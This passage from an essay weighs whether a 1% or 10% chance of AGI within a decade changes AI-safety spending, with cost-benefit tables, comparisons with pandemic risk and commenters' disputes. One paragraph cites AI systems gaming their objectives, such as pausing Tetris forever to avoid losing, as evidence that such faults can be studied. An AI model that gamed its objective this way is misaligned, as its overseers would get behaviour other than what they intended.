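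The example takes *V* from Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, value an American life at $7 million (the low end of a range the US government uses) and discount the future by 7% a year. On these assumptions, cutting the risk over a decade by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to Americans, so avoiding a certain catastrophe is worth $646 trillion. For *h*, the example uses Ord's estimate of a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives within a century. The 1% used for *a*, the share of the harm that each programme averts, is invented.

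The benefit is then about $13 billion if the chance of AGI is 1%, $26 billion if it is 2%, and $129 billion if it is 10%.

| Cost of the programme | AGI at 1% | AGI at 2% | AGI at 10% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it | 0.8% |
| $50 billion | Not worth it | Not worth it | Worth it | 3.9% |
| $200 billion | Not worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it | 15% |

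Shulman and Thornley think American work on AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion over a decade. At that cost, the 2018 dispute doesn't affect the result, but at $50 billion the result depends on it. The table also leaves out AGI that arrives after ten years. Research done now might still help then, so a programme that fails this test could pass one that covers a longer period.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much a society should spend if it ignores future generations. In the main version of the model, spending can remove at most half of the extinction risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. A 1% risk of extinction then justifies spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, a 2% risk justifies 23.2%, and a 0.1% risk justifies no spending.

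These are risks of extinction, not probabilities of AGI. If AGI has a 20% chance of causing extinction, a 10% chance of AGI means a 2% risk of extinction, and Jones's answer is to spend 23.2% of GDP. A 1% chance of AGI means a 0.2% risk, and solving the model's equations for that risk gives zero spending. Spending starts when the chance of AGI reaches about 1.2%, which is inside Baumann's range.

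Nobody knows how to spend trillions of dollars a year on AI safety, so the larger figures are not practical advice. The model and the table also lead to different conclusions about what to do at 1%, mainly because they differ on how much harm the money averts. The table assumes that averting 1% of the harm takes $10 billion, while in Jones's model it takes about $800 billion, 80 times as much. Baumann and his opponents differed by a factor of five to ten. A funder might therefore learn more by finding out whether safety research works than by refining the probability of AGI.

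*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to using such probabilities in policy at all, because governments have to prioritise and don't, for example, worry much about alien invasions. A break-even point helps a little, because it is easier to judge whether a probability is above 0.8% than to estimate the probability itself. But a government would still have to guess *h* and *a*, and its evidence for those is hardly better than its evidence for the probability.

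For some decisions, the difference between 1% and 10% barely matters. A career plan that would succeed in ten years only if AGI has not arrived by then keeps 98% of its value at Baumann's upper figure and 90% at the figure he disputed, so the difference would matter only when choosing between nearly equal plans. Elmore (2025) goes further in *Enough about AI timelines*, saying that most new forecasts make no difference to anyone with a strong intervention. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development. The claim seems right about research that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, but a pause has large enough drawbacks that the probability should matter.

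### AI compared with pandemics

One reply to the reader who asked about the asteroid was that the exact number does matter, because AI is not the only threat. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% and the risk from pandemics at 10% should probably work on something different from someone who puts them the other way round.

Whether AI poses a greater risk than engineered pandemics depends on the probability of AGI. Ord, whom Shulman and Thornley quote, puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 3% over a century, or 0.3% a decade if it is constant. With a 20% chance of catastrophe given AGI, the risk from AI over the decade is 0.2% if AGI has a 1% chance, 0.4% if it has a 2% chance, and 2% if it has a 10% chance. The risk from AI is therefore slightly lower than the risk from engineered pandemics in the first case, slightly higher in the second, and more than six times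 as high in the third. The ranking again changes within Baumann's own range.

Where the next dollar should go depends on more than the size of a risk. Work against engineered pandemics also helps against ordinary ones, which have a historical record. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. They argue that the pandemic measures they recommend would pay for themselves by making such outbreaks slightly rarer, even if nobody ever engineers a deadlier virus. That is a good reason to put pandemics first if the probability of artificial general intelligence within ten years is 1%, but the case is much less clear at 10%.

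### Chappell's minimal argument

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks a very small probability is enough to justify action. When other philosophers dismiss AI risk, he usually can't tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it anyway. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, argues against both positions:

1. Humanity will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, and reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance that this happens within five years.
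2. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long. Even if AI improves gradually, people could slowly lose control of their future.
3. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment, and a 1% chance within a decade of building something this dangerous is one.
4. AI risk therefore warrants urgent investigation and precautions.

Superintelligence is harder to build than AGI, but a person who accepted Baumann's upper figure could still accept this argument.

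A commenter called fergusq, who works in AI research, rejected the 1% figure. He argued that the starting probability for any given decade should be far lower, and that language models are not on the path to superintelligence. He added that AI safety would be a poor use of effective altruists' money even at 1%. In his view, it isn't neglected, since companies, universities and governments already work on it, and nobody can do useful research on a technology that does not exist.

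The point about neglect is a reason to spend the next dollar elsewhere, but it doesn't count against Chappell's conclusion, which is only that somebody should give the risk serious attention. The point about research is too strong, because existing systems already show some of the relevant faults. Shulman and Thornley mention one system that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another that had learned to reach a coin at the right end of a video game level and kept running right after researchers moved it. Researchers can study these faults now, though nobody knows how well the remedies will work on AGI.

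David Mathers, another commenter, thought fergusq was too sure of his own judgement. Other well-informed people disagree with fergusq, and Mathers argued that if he gives them even a small chance of being right about current methods, it is hard to keep his estimate far below 1%.

A different commenter put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million. Even if the chance of AGI in that time is only 1%, this estimate implies at most a 1 in 100,000 chance that AGI, if built, would kill everyone within the decade. Chappell and this commenter could agree about timelines and still disagree about what to do.

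Chappell makes a good case for investigating the risk. His argument doesn't show how much to spend, a question he says needs further discussion.

### The 10% date as a deadline

Greg Colbourn argues that people should prepare for AGI by the date when its probability reaches 10%, rather than 50%. In the 2022 version of the argument, *AGI x-risk timelines*, he borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He thought that if astronomers saw something with a 10% chance of being an alien spacecraft heading for Earth, humanity would do much more than it was doing about AGI.

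Much of the discussion was about whether the 10% was right. Colbourn saw an increasingly broad consensus for 10% within ten years, and cited Karnofsky's estimate of more than 10% within fourteen. Stefan Schubert replied that this was neither a consensus nor an estimate for ten years. Colbourn conceded that Karnofsky's estimate came to only 6% or 7% over ten years, but said the difference would hardly affect what he did. When Peter Wildeford asked what effective altruists should do differently, Colbourn's suggestions included devoting 100 to 1,000 times more resources to the problem.

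By January 2026, Colbourn thought there was a 10% chance of AGI that year (*AI risk timelines*). He no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, so he now saw AGI's arrival as the deadline for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI. He got his figure by combining public forecasts, and fergusq objected that these were not really about AGI. One of the forecasting questions requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, work out what pronouns refer to, do fairly well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A company could train one network for exactly those tasks, and it would not be dangerous. Colbourn answered that a system able to do all four would be general enough to do many other things, including AI research. That is possible, but the question doesn't require it, so the 10% is weak support for an emergency treaty.

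Marcus Abramovitch thought AGI had less than a 10% chance of arriving in 2026 and less than a 10% chance of causing doom if it did. He still considered AI risk among the most important things to work on.

Colbourn is right that the median is usually a bad deadline for avoiding a disaster, but 10% is not always the right alternative. The choice depends on how much worse it is to be late than early. Suppose each year of being ready too early does one unit of harm and each year of being late does nine. Postponing the deadline by a year avoids one unit of harm if AGI has not yet arrived and adds nine if it has, so postponing stops being worthwhile when the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 10%. If being late is 99 times as bad as being early, the right deadline is the date when that chance reaches 1%. Anyone who expects humanity to die if it is unprepared should therefore want a deadline well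 before the 10% date. Even on Baumann's estimate, the chance reaches 1% within ten years.

However, a deadline is useful only if people can meet it. Setting one for this year will not produce a treaty that takes five years to negotiate. Ord prefers a mixture of projects, some for the possibility that AGI comes soon and others that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding an organisation or training researchers. One reply to his essay argued that most people should still concentrate on the early scenarios, because less work will have been done if AGI comes early and because it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. Ord agrees that governments should do more to prepare for early AGI, but suspects that the people already working on AI risk may be focusing on it too much.

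### The cost of a false alarm

One of Baumann's readers worried that if people warn of AGI within ten years and it doesn't arrive, the public might dismiss them as alarmists and ignore them later, when the danger is closer. This reader preferred to talk about a significant chance of AGI in twenty or thirty years, and to point out that making it safe might take that long. Another reader replied that a forecast's effect on people's reputations is a separate question from whether it is the best guess.

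Warning about an unlikely event can damage even a perfect forecaster's reputation. If the chance of AGI really is 10%, nine out of ten such warnings will be followed by no AGI. Ord says most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the prediction failed. He expects this to happen to *AI 2027*, because many news outlets reported its illustrative scenario as a precise prediction. One of the scenario's writers explained in a comment on Ord's essay that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing, and that changing the date in a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work.

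Forecasters can limit the damage by stating clearly how likely they are to be wrong. When asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 1.9% chance of hitting Earth, IAWN also said it had about a 98% chance of missing. Ord suggests telling people that leading AI forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is less memorable than a single predicted year, but harder to discredit.

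A false alarm also takes resources from other causes. Arguments about AI risk had redirected millions of dollars and many careers by the time *80,000 Hours' Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* was published. Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supported the growth of AI safety as a field, but he wanted much better analysis of the arguments before he would urge people to leave other work that seemed quite good.

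In the worked example, whether overestimating or underestimating the risk is the worse mistake depends on the programme's price. If a programme costs $50 billion, underestimating is worse. A government that refuses to fund it because it believes the chance of AGI is 1% forgoes $79 billion if the true chance is 10%, while a government that funds it because it believes the chance is 10% loses $37 billion if the true chance is 1%. If the programme costs $100 billion, overestimating is worse, with a loss of $87 billion against $29 billion. The losses from a long pause in AI development could be far larger than the price of either programme, because a pause would also delay any medical and economic benefits of AI, so it needs a higher probability of harm to justify it.

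### Tiny probabilities of vast outcomes

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose a stranger promises to save ten quadrillion lives by magic if you hand over your wallet. If you give this a one in a trillion chance, the expected benefit is 10,000 lives, yet hardly anyone thinks you should pay. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging".

Arguments about extinction can have the same flaw if they count everyone who might ever live. If counting future generations makes a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad, the $200 billion programme breaks even at only a 0.015% chance of AGI, and the difference between 1% and 10% no longer matters. By the same reasoning, almost any sacrifice would be worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley say that this reasoning "overshoots", because it would have governments cut pensions, medical care and parks for tiny reductions in risk, which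 voters would never accept. They avoid the problem in their own calculation by using the ordinary value of American lives, and about 80% of the benefit goes to people alive today.

One proposed solution is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 had roughly that chance of dying within the next day and did not worry about it. A 1% chance of AGI is a hundred times higher. People also take precautions against much smaller risks. Around 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, or about 1 in 8,000, and that risk is enough to justify seat belts. So the worry does not apply to a probability as large as 1%.

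The worry is harder to dismiss if the relevant probability is the chance that a programme makes a difference. With a 1% chance of AGI, the programme in the example has a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is below Buffon's cut-off. With a 10% chance of AGI, it has a 1 in 5,000 chance, which is above the cut-off. If 10,000 people work on the programme, each person's share of that chance is far smaller. But a rule of ignoring chances that small would stop them from doing something worthwhile as a group, and would also rule out a lot of ordinary safety work. It is more sensible to judge the programme as a whole, and to be suspicious if its benefits exceed its costs only because someone has assigned an astronomical value to what is at stake.

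Bouchard, in the comments on Chappell's post, questions which ideas deserve a 1% probability. About 1.2 billion people believe in Hinduism, including many more professors and scientists than believe in near-term AGI, and the stakes would be very large if it were true. Bouchard asks whether everyone should therefore give it more than 1%. Mathers replies that AGI breaks no known law of physics and that companies with a record of striking advances are trying to build it, which are reasons to take AGI seriously whatever the stakes.
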